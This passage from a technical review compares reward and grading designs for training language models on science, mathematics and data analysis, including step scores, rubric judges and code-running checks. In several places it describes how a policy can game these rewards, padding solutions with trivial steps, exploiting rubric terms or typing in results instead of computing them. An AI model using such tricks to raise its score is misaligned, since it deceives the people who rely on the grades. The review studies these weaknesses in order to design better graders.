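| 5. Kinetic energy on return | 36 − 12 = 24 J | 36 − 18 = 18 J |

Friction acts in the same direction as gravity while the block moves up, so X should have added the two forces. X's other four steps follow correctly from its own numbers.

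All-or-nothing scoring checks only the last value. Fraction-of-steps scoring compares all five values with the reference. Dependency-aware scoring recalculates each step from the response's own earlier results, so it deducts credit for a mistake only at the step where it occurs. The table compares the three methods on a group of four responses, with GRPO advantages in parentheses.

| Response | All-or-nothing | Fraction of steps | Dependency-aware |
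|---|---|---|---|
| W: no errors | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.21) | 1 (+1.00) |
| X: sign error in step 1 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.21) | 0.8 (+0.33) |
| Y: sign error in step 5 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.8 (+0.73) | 0.8 (+0.33) |
| Z: unrelated errors in steps 2 to 5 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.2 (−0.73) | 0.2 (−1.67) |

Fraction-of-steps scoring penalizes X five times for one mistake and ranks it below Z, which contains four. Dependency-aware scoring fixes that, but it gives X and Y positive advantages, so training makes two wrong answers more likely. It may also be too lenient, because the error in X could have been caught by working out the return journey from X's own distance, which gives (10 − 2) × 4.5 = 36 J instead of 18 J.

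In the half-life task, the same approach could help with rollout C, which had a wrong number but a well-rated method. Suppose its script fits a decay constant of 0.0116 per second. The half-life is then ln 2 / 0.0116, or about 60 seconds. If C reports 86 seconds, a program can detect the missing factor of ln 2 and show that the fit may be fine.

### Scores for formulas, graphs and subproblems

Some scientific benchmarks already give partial credit by rule. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, measure how close a final formula is to the reference. A program turns both formulas into trees, with a node for each number, variable and operation, and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Dividing by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives r, and the score is

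- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

A single error can change several parts of the final answer. Let E be the block's initial energy, G the pull of gravity along the slope and f the friction. The right answer simplifies to E(G − f)/(G + f), while X's sign error leads to E(G − 3f)/(G − f). On one natural way of drawing the trees, the right answer has twelve nodes and changing X's answer into it takes three edits, so r is 0.25 and X scores 35.

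In tests from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.5 with this partial credit, although only 36.9% of its answers were right. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems scored this way separate models about as well as 1,500 scored only as right or wrong. The method ignores the derivation and treats all nodes alike, so a formula with impossible units may lose no more points than one with a wrong factor of 2.

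Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, do score the derivation. They represent each reference solution as a graph of formulas, with arrows from each formula to those that depend on it. A program finds the formulas that the response matches. To compare two equations, it gives random values to all variables but one and checks that both equations have the same solutions for the last. The score is

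S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|

Here F is the set of reference formulas, M is the set of matched ones, and Anc(M) contains everything the matched formulas depend on. A response that states the correct distance of 3 m and then makes an error gets credit for steps 1 to 3, even if it skipped the first two.

GPT-5 scored 54.1% by this measure but got only 29.4% of final answers right. On 70 solutions that experts also graded, the measure's scores had a modest rank correlation of 0.346 with the experts' grades. The correlation was weaker for a language model that marked solutions only right or wrong (0.294) and for an older step-by-step method that ignored dependencies (0.213).

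When a response matches a formula in the PRISM-Physics graph, it also gets credit for that formula's prerequisites. Later steps made wrong by an early error get no credit, so if the reference contains the values in the first table, X still gets 0. Because every formula in the graph leads to a final answer, a response that matches the only final answer gets full marks even if its earlier steps are wrong. The score is therefore useful for distinguishing among responses that fail, but it can't be used to identify right answers with bad reasoning.

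SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, divides each research problem into ordered subproblems with their own tests. *SciWalker* (2026) describes 8,178 generated problems in this format and a training run that used the tests as rewards. Code for a subproblem earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and the trainer compares eight attempts at the same subproblem. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SciCode's subproblems rose from 29.3% to 39.2%. No run used the same problems with only a final test, so the gain may come from the new data rather than the partial credit. One bug can also make a rollout lose reward twice, since later code builds on functions from earlier subproblems.

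Physics training has also used judges to give partial credit for intermediate steps. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward that combines a check of the final answer with a judge's rubric scores for setting up the physics and for carrying out the calculation.

Training with partial credit can also produce a worse model than training without it. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) compared two rewards for training a vision-language model on physics problems. The first was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the second added small terms for formatting, consistent dimensions, well-formed symbols and respect for conservation laws. The model trained with the simpler reward scored higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and tied on the fourth. According to Yang, the extra terms mostly reordered wrong answers by format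 instead of physics. None of those terms checked whether a particular step was right, so the experiment is evidence against rewarding surface features of good physics more than against rewarding correct steps.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has an older answer to the worry that rewards for progress will distract from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recall a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in tiny circles. It earned a reward for moving toward its destination and lost nothing for moving away. Their remedy is to assign a number to every state, called its potential Φ, and to reward only changes in it:

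F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Partial credit for an intermediate step can be given as an extra reward, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, the potential Φ assigns a value to each state, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If a cyclist's potential rises as it nears the goal and γ = 1, riding away loses exactly what riding closer gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of potential, and that no other kind of extra reward for moves between states can guarantee this in every environment.

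When a model writes a solution, the state is the text so far, and Φ could be the share of reference steps the model has completed. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a response add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). The guarantee requires Φ to return to a fixed value, normally 0, when the response ends. Response Y would therefore earn 0.2 for each of its first four steps and lose all 0.8 when it ends.

Most step rewards for language models add credit during a rollout and never subtract it at the end, which breaks the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Because text only grows, almost any step rewards can be written as changes in a potential Φ, defined as the credit earned so far. If the trainer does subtract that credit at the end, every rollout for a prompt gets the same total extra reward, and GRPO removes it when subtracting the group's mean. Proper shaping can therefore help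 only a trainer that gives different steps different advantages. Comparing step scores across rollouts breaks another condition of the guarantee, because the reward for a step then depends on what the other rollouts did.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the original idea. A program computes a potential from a graph of the task's requirements, then rewards or penalizes each action by the change in that potential, so an agent can't gain by breaking a requirement and restoring it. But the sum of these rewards still grows with progress unless the potential returns to a fixed value at the end.

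### Rubric credit for single steps

Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, uses a judge to attach each rubric verdict to the step it concerns:

1. Before training, GPT-5 solves each problem several times, and a check of the answers separates right solutions from wrong ones. GPT-5 then compares the two sets and writes criteria of three types: good standard steps, known errors, and optional extras such as a cross-check.
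2. The policy writes its solution in numbered steps. The judge decides which criteria apply and names the step for each.
3. The standard steps share a budget of 0.8 points, the errors −1 and the extras 1. Each criterion gets an equal part of its type's budget, so a longer rubric doesn't raise the total.
4. The trainer adds up the points at each step and normalizes them across the rollouts.
5. It adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the final answer:

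Aᵢₖ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ + (dᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here rᵢ is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the required format, and dᵢₖ is the rubric score of step k in rollout i.

Suppose the judge finds the sign error in X's first step and gives the other three responses equal credit there. The second term is −1.73 for X and +0.58 for the others. Only W has the right answer, so the first term is −0.58 for X, Y and Z. X's first step therefore gets a total advantage of −0.58 − 1.73 = −2.31, while the correct first steps of Y and Z get −0.58 + 0.58 = 0. Training no longer penalizes those correct steps for the mistakes that followed, but it doesn't reinforce them either.

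The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The middle row shows results for applying one rubric score to the whole response, as Gunjal and colleagues do.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

With the whole-response rubric, 48.1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to competition problems looped, for example by repeatedly restarting or rechecking the same work. With SRaR, 26.5% did. Xie and colleagues also report that every correct answer from SRaR was reached through correct steps, but this is based on 30 solutions, 14 of them correct.

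A rollout can still inflate its advantage by gaming the rubric, although the paper claims that keeping rubric scores out of the group's baseline prevents this. The rubric term is still part of the advantage, and in a group of eight it can reach +2.65 for a step that the judge singles out, which easily outweighs a wrong answer. Keeping the two scores separate also made little difference, since merging them before normalization gave an accuracy of 72.1 instead of 72.5. Normalizing across rollouts mattered far more. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.8 and the policy learned to write its solution as a single step.

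A remaining weakness is that SRaR compares steps by number. If one response combines steps 1 and 2, SRaR compares its second step with other responses' second steps, even though it does different work.

### A step scorer only when every rollout fails

VeriGate limits the judge's role further. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the update uses only the checker. If every rollout fails, the trainer turns to a process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual steps. Each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps in the response:

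cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,Sᵢ

Response i has Sᵢ steps. The trainer normalizes these sums by subtracting their group mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The idea is that a step deserves credit if good work follows from it.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 27.8% accuracy on six benchmarks with VeriGate and 24.8% with ordinary GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 43.6% and 42.0%. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so small benchmarks with low scores dominate them. The gate itself seems important. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 41.6% with the gate and 34.0% when it learned from step scores on every problem. Its accuracy on primary-school problems was 72.1% with VeriGate and 31.2% when it learned from the product of the step scores.

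Adding up later scores can favor earlier steps and longer responses, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose step scores lie between 0 and 1 and every response in a group has five steps, each with a score of 0.8. The sums are 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, so the first step gets an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, although their scores are equal. If one response has ten such steps, its first sum is 8.0, so it gains from being longer. The version without accumulation still had a lower average, 25.3%, so the benefit of accumulation may outweigh the distortion at this scale.

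### Mixing process and outcome rewards

A simpler option is a weighted sum of a process reward, which scores the steps, and an outcome reward, which scores the answer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tried five mixtures of the two in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using a model with half a billion parameters. A program checks both the steps and the answer, and the process reward is the share of steps whose calculation matches the reference solution. The tasks were primary-school word problems, and the model solved 33.1% of them before training.

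| Weight on steps | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. The responses were long and repetitive, and sometimes contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a weight of 0.1 largely prevented these problems but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so the step reward probably checks the answer too, which may explain why it led to such high accuracy on its own.

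The dip at a weight of 0.1 may be due to chance. Palandye and colleagues ran each mixture once, and the figures for reasoning and length come from 45 questions. Results could well differ for larger models and longer problems.

Such a mixture still gives the whole response a single number. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier version that uses the average score from a process reward model, so two responses with equal averages get equal rewards even if their errors are in different places.

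### Ranking responses without adding up checks

Every score so far requires someone to decide how much weight each step or check gets. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that decision with a method called POLPO (Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization). POLPO ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

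Suppose three programs have the results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests. POLPO ranks the first above the third. It leaves the second unranked against both because the second passes a test that they fail. Ranking by pass rate would put the second below the first and level with the third.

POLPO gives each response a score, β log(π/π_ref), that says how much more likely the policy is to write it than a fixed reference model is. The constant β sets the scale. A standard ranking model converts these scores into a probability for every complete ordering of the group. Training then raises the total probability of all orderings that agree with the established comparisons. In the example this total reduces to

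P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₃))

The second program's score has cancelled, so the update neither rewards nor penalizes it.

Yamashita and colleagues use a small task to show how training on pass rate can go wrong. A policy has to assemble a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. There is one check for each input from 1 to 60, and only 33 requires "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained on pass rate satisfied 98.07% of the checks on average, but its chance of passing the check for 33 was 0.03%. The chance was 99.28% for a policy trained with POLPO.

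A program that fails only on the input 33 passes 59 of 60 checks, or 98.3%, so the average hides the failure almost entirely. Pass rate also ranks a program that handles 33 but fails several easy inputs below one that handles those easy inputs but fails on 33. This ranking probably trained the policy away from handling 33, the piece it needed. POLPO doesn't rank either of those two programs above the other.

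The gains on real programming problems are smaller. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed every test on 44.7% of problems with POLPO, 42.5% with GRPO on pass rate and 41.5% with GRPO on complete success. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9%, 66.6% and 66.5%. On a dataset of prompts with up to five constraints, the model satisfied all of them 61.3% of the time with POLPO and 57.1% with GRPO on pass rate. A simpler method that trains on pairs of responses using the same dominance rule reached 61.0%, so much of the benefit there seems to come from the rule itself.

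If no response in a group dominates another, POLPO gets no signal. This becomes more likely when requirements conflict.

The rule works well on the half-life rollouts. With the checker and judge scores as its two requirements, B beats the other three, and A and C both beat D. A and C stay unranked against each other, which was the only hard comparison. But Yamashita and colleagues used only yes-or-no checks. With raw judge scores, a meaningless lead of 0.01 would count as dominance, so a developer would first have to convert the scores into a few broad grades.

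### Padding and alternative routes

When the reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, a policy can raise its score by adding easy steps. A response with three correct steps out of five scores 0.6, and adding five trivial but correct steps raises that to 0.8. Palandye and colleagues penalized responses with more than 1.5 times the reference number of steps, but the policy trained only on the step reward still wrote far too many steps.

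Scoring a solution by the fraction of reference steps it completes, counting each step at most once, removes most of the incentive to pad it with extra steps. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) instead builds a graph of which steps the later reasoning and the answer use, and treats a correct step as redundant if nothing depends on it.

Easy steps can also come late in a problem, where a policy might guess them without solving the earlier ones. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has the policy answer m sub-questions before the main one and uses the reward

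R = (β/m) Σᵢ Πᵢ + (1 − β) · Πₘ · correct

In this formula, Πᵢ is 1 only if the first i sub-answers are all correct, and β is the weight on the sub-questions. A response that gets the third of five sub-answers wrong earns 2β/5 even if the last two are correct. This stops lucky guesses from earning credit, but it penalizes an early slip as harshly as possible, so X would get nothing. A developer therefore has to decide whether guessing or double punishment is the greater problem.

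Valid alternative solutions are harder to score fairly. A shorter solution to the slope problem divides the initial energy by the net force to get the distance, 36 / 12 = 3 m, and multiplies that by the net force on the way down, 8 × 3 = 24 J. This response never states the deceleration or the energy lost to friction, so it matches only three of the five reference values and scores 0.6, less than the 0.8 Y gets for a wrong answer.

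Giving every correct final answer full marks, and using step scores only to separate failures, avoids penalizing correct answers reached by an unexpected route. An attempt that takes such a route but ends in a wrong answer can still miss out on partial credit. Programs can recognize some alternative routes. *DocMIDE* (2026), which trains models to combine values from documents, accepts the values in any order, provided each new step uses the previous verified result and one value not yet used. The same rule rejects disconnected steps.

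Other graders assess the response's own derivation. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of physics olympiad problems, gives each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution has a small mistake, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. *PHYRD* (2026), which covers research-level theoretical physics, also accepts any valid derivation. It doesn't penalize errors that the response explicitly corrects, but it treats an answer as incomplete if a required argument contains an unresolved contradiction. The human markers in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gave full credit to other valid methods if the response showed enough reasoning.

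Rules like these usually need a judge, whose errors then affect the reward again. For the slope problem, a program could do part of the judging by checking each equation in a response against the true forces, speeds and distances. It would accept every line of the shorter solution. But it couldn't determine whether a true equation was useful, and it would again penalize X for all five steps.

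## How are hybrid graders built for science and data analysis?

Most of the experiments so far used problems with a known final answer. Medical advice, a replicated research paper or a report on a company's data often has no such answer, so the grader's designer must decide what evidence the judge will see and how much of it a program will produce. Some well-known systems have no program in the reward, so they are a useful baseline for those that do.

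### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues assembled two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

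"Rubrics as Rewards" compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall. Compared with training on a direct 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, whereas a program scored nearly all the GPQA answers, so the GPQA gain is more independent of the training judge.

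A direct rating is a weak baseline because the judge has neither a rubric nor a reference answer. In another experiment, the team trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other prompts.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
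| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Using either a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and using a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. In the paper's table, the weakest rubric method beats the reference answer alone by only 0.3 points, although the paper calls this difference significant.

The weights mattered less than the range of criteria. In another set of runs, using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

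Explicit aggregation can give a program's verdicts a fixed weight in a hybrid reward, an advantage that these scores don't measure. With implicit aggregation, the program's result can affect the reward only through text that the judge reads, and the judge may give it little weight.

### Where a program could help a medical rubric

One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150 milliequivalents, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

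The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. In explicit aggregation, each essential criterion is worth 1 point, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that does the calculation correctly but recommends the full 780 without any warning loses 1 point for the dose, 0.7 for not explaining why the first dose should be partial and 0.9 for the pitfall. It still earns 2.7 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.51. A program could extract the recommended dose and compare it with 150. If the developer used that check as a gate, the response would get a reward of 0.

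The pitfall in this rubric could make things worse because it describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. Gunjal and colleagues intend pitfalls to describe good behavior, such as avoiding misinformation, so a response earns points by meeting them. A judge that reads this pitfall literally would award the 0.9 points to the dangerous response and raise its reward to 0.68. A developer can catch this kind of mistake by scoring a few deliberately bad answers before training.

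Flaws in a question can also carry over into its rubric. One chemistry prompt is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently meaning emulsifiers, and 4 of the rubric's 24 positive points are for explaining them. The reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the model that wrote the rubric had to make up most of the other criteria.

Programmatic checks can also be assigned by problem instead of by criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. But each problem had only one kind of grader, so the result doesn't show how to score a response that needs both.

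### A judge with access to the source

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave the judge evidence that the policy never saw. They started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from OSTI, the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A language model turned passages into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion listed the elements a response must contain, expected keywords and scoring instructions.

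During training, the policy receives only the question. The judge receives the question, the response, the rubric and the source passage, and awards criterion j up to its weight, wⱼ, in points. The reward is the total points awarded divided by the sum of the weights. The only programmatic check is on the format of the judge's scores, and the reward is 0 if they fail it.

Because only the judge sees the passage, the policy can't earn points by copying from it, and the judge doesn't have to rely on its memory of the subject. In the half-life task, the judge could similarly have a laboratory log showing which readings came from a faulty detector. It could then compare the policy's choice of outliers with those readings, instead of assessing only whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

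The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored it on held-out questions using the same judge, with the same access to the passages. The original model earned 26.1% of the available points, a version fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs from the documents earned 41.8%, and the version trained with the rubric reward earned 71.7%. Because the same judge supplied the training reward, some of this increase could come from answers that score higher with the judge without being better.

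The other tests don't depend on that judge.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The large gains on GPQA are encouraging but hard to interpret. The original model scored about as well as guessing among the four options, and some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form. On Diamond, the gain is 16 more correct answers out of 198. Only one training run used the rubric reward. The team also didn't run the fine-tuned version on these tests, so ordinary fine-tuning on the documents might have helped as much.

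Bhattarai and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using many criteria. Suppose the judge's error on each criterion, measured as a fraction of the available points, is independent of the others and has variance τ². The variance of the error in the total reward is then

Var = τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (Σⱼ wⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

With equal weights, M_eff is the number of criteria. For the half-life rubric, with weights of 4, 4 and 2, it is 100/36, or about 2.8, so the noise variance falls to a little over a third of its value for one criterion. But this judge scores all the criteria in a single reply, so a misreading of the response will probably make several scores wrong in the same direction, and those errors won't average out.

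### PaperBench and the replication of research

The only way to find out whether a script works is to run it, even if it looks right to a judge. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into a benchmark where AI agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent has to write all the code without using the original code, and submit it with one script that reproduces the results.

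Grading has three stages:

1. A program copies the submission to a fresh machine, runs the script and records the log and output files. This helps separate results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed in.
2. A judge decides whether the submission meets each of the paper's detailed requirements. There are 8,316 across the 20 papers, and every verdict is pass or fail.
3. The requirements form a tree. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores beneath it, and the score at the root is the final result.

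The judge sees different evidence for each of the three types of requirement. For code development, it reads the source code. For execution, it also reads the log of the run. For matching results, it sees the log and output files but not the source code, so it can't give credit for a result just because the code looks like it could produce it.

Suppose each result in a paper has a code requirement with weight 1, an execution requirement with weight 1 and a result requirement with weight 2. If an agent writes all the code correctly, but the script crashes at the start, it gets 1/4 for each result and so 25% overall. A judge that read only the code would give it 100%.

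Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which grades only the code requirements and doesn't run the submission. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its results on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48). Published scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same variant. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses a small subset of Code-Dev.

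In PaperBench, a program runs the agent's code and a model judge interprets the results. The judge is useful because agents can save their results in any format, and a requirement may describe a pattern, such as accuracy falling when a component is removed. But even simple numerical comparisons then depend on the judge, whose agreement with experts was good but imperfect. If the task specified an output format, code could make many of those comparisons.

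Scores on PaperBench have risen sharply since 2025, when the best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. In the results Qwen published with Qwen3.8 in August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5 and Claude Fable 5 88.8. The benchmark now has little room to separate the best models, but rerunning the work before judging it is still sound practice. The rubrics are harder to copy, because each paper's rubric took several weeks to write with one of that paper's authors.

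### How VeriGraph traces a conclusion to the data

*VeriGraph* applies a similar idea within training. Its agent analyzes data by writing Python, but it also has to record how each conclusion follows from the data. Three operations build this record:

- *Bind* turns a value in the program into a written claim. The software rejects the claim unless it contains at least one value taken from an existing variable.
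- *Infer* draws a new claim from earlier ones and gives a reason. The software rejects premises that aren't already recorded as claims.
- *Submit* marks the claims that make up the final answer.

In the paper's example, a user asks which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 items and uses 30 a day, and new stock takes six days to arrive. Code calculates that A will run out in four days, two days before new stock can arrive, while the other two have enough. The agent binds these results as claims and infers that A should come first. Anyone who questions the answer can inspect the individual calculation or inference behind it.

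The training reward has three main parts:

R = 0.40 · (share of code runs that succeed) + 0.15 · (average inference score) + 0.35 · (answer score / 3)

A program computes the first part of the reward. For the second, a judge gives each inference +1 if the premises support it and a negative score if they don't (−0.5 in the main text, −1 in the appendix). For the third, a judge rates the final answer from 0 to 3, but only if the agent submitted one and at least one of its code runs succeeded. The trainer takes a weighted sum of the three parts, penalizes missing answers and overlong responses, and then limits the total to between −0.3 and 0.8.

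These settings can give an answer with severe errors a higher reward than a correct one. If the judge rates an answer 1 for severe errors, but all its code ran and every inference was valid, its reward is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.67. A completely correct answer that came straight from a calculation has no inferences, so it gets 0 for that part. If a third of its code runs failed along the way, its reward is 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62. This case is probably not rare, because failed runs are a normal part of debugging.

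The upper limit also distorts scores by shrinking the gap between partly correct answers (rated 2) and fully correct ones (rated 3). With perfect code and inferences, an answer rated 2 gets 0.78, and one rated 3 gets 0.80 instead of 0.90, so the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

Even so, the combined reward worked much better than the judge's rating of the answer alone. The team first used supervised training to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to use the three operations, then compared the two rewards. The overall score is the average across four data-analysis benchmarks. The grounding rate is the share of the answers' factual claims that a judge considers supported by the recorded evidence.

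| Training | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Then answer rating only | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Then full reward | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Training on the answer rating alone left the model worse than it was before training. The paper attributes this to a preference for long, redundant analyses. The comparison removes the execution and inference parts together, so we can't tell whether the program's check or the judge's extra verdicts made the difference.

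A claim can also be false even when it traces fully back to the data. One of the paper's sample reports, on card payments, gives fee rates of 10% to 99%, with an average of 54.3%. The numbers come from the data file, and the claim passed the structural check. But no card network takes half of every sale, so the agent almost certainly misread the unit. A rule limiting fee rates to a plausible range would catch this error without a judge, but someone would have to think of the rule beforehand.

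### Checks that the reviewer writes for itself

*ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge decide which checks to run. The system supervises an agent that enters competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants build predictive models and a program ranks their submissions on hidden data. In one task, the agent had to recognize spoken commands. A wrong file path caused every test clip to load as silence without an error message, so the agent labeled all 158,538 clips "unknown". The judge examined the prediction file, found identical probabilities for every clip and traced the problem to the path.

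The reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its own workspace and read-only access to the agent's files. It works as follows:

1. Every 10 or 20 turns, depending on the benchmark, and again when the agent tries to finish, the reviewer looks through the agent's files and the record of its actions.
2. For each criterion, it can write and run a program, for example to recompute a validation score. It can also decide that reading is enough.
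3. It gives each criterion a probability that the agent has met it, a score for how much it matters at this stage, a reason and a suggested fix.
4. The agent sees only criteria with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6.

The system has no overall score. It started with 19 criteria, nearly all drawn from a comparison of strong and weak attempts at easier competitions. The reviewer can add more for a particular task. On a house-price competition, it added a test for predictions that vary much less than real prices, a sign that the model's predictions for expensive and cheap houses are too close to the average.

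In the half-life task, such a reviewer could fit the curve and examine the residuals, the gaps between the measured and fitted counts. If the agent had ignored background radiation, the late readings would tend to lie above the curve. A developer might not think of that test for every dataset, but a reviewer that can write code could add it while grading.

The table shows how the agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next, ranked on the Kaggle leaderboards. Each figure is the average percentile of the best of five attempts, counting tasks with no valid submission as 0.

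| Setup | Easier tasks (38) | Harder tasks (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts afresh each time | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| Agent keeps its files between attempts | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Plus reviewer that only reads | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| Plus reviewer that runs code, fixed criteria | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Full system | 69.0 | 36.1 |

On the easier tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the agent's files. Letting the reviewer run code added 6.0 points on the easier tasks and 4.3 on the harder ones, although the second gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The ability to add criteria helped more on the harder tasks, where the gain was 4.3 points.

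A reviewer that runs code can still give unhelpful feedback. The team also tried DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs code to check each step and rates the step 0, 0.5 or 1. With its feedback, the agent scored 54.6 on the easier tasks and 23.1 on the harder ones, worse than with no reviewer. This suggests that a poor reviewer can be worse than none, but it isn't a fair test of step ratings against rubrics, because DataPRM is probably a much weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

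### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A data analysis rubric that only checks whether a response mentions a problem can give credit for the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a benchmark of computational biology problems that require a model to choose an analysis, revise its assumptions and decide when a result is reliable. The accompanying paper, *GeneBench-Pro*, reports that the best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, passed 31.5% of the 129 problems. Models often completed large parts of the work and spotted warning signs in the data, but then ignored them when choosing a method.

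Suppose the half-life rubric gave points for discussing background radiation. A policy could earn those points with one sentence and then fit a curve that ignores the background. A better criterion would require the fit to account for the background, which the grader can check by running the fit on simulated counts.

### Training results and evaluation results

The table compares the five designs.

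| System | What code does | What the judge scores | Combination | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Nothing in the reward | Each criterion, or the response as a whole | Weighted sum, or one rating | Training |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Checks the format of the judge's scores | Each criterion, using a hidden source | Weighted sum | Training |
| Starace and colleagues | Reruns the submission | Each requirement, pass or fail | Weighted averages up a tree | Evaluation |
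| *VeriGraph* | Runs the analysis and checks links to the data | Each inference, and the answer from 0 to 3 | Gate on the answer score, then weighted sum | Training |
| Naik and colleagues | Runs checks that the reviewer writes | Each criterion, by probability and importance | No total; thresholds select the feedback | Supervision during the task |

Only VeriGraph trained a policy on both program and judge scores. The two rubric systems above it in the table also improved their policies through training, but their gains are evidence about judges, since no program assessed the content of the responses. PaperBench's scores, which come only from evaluation, show that a judge can grade work that a program has rerun. They don't show how a policy would behave if it trained on those grades for thousands of steps.

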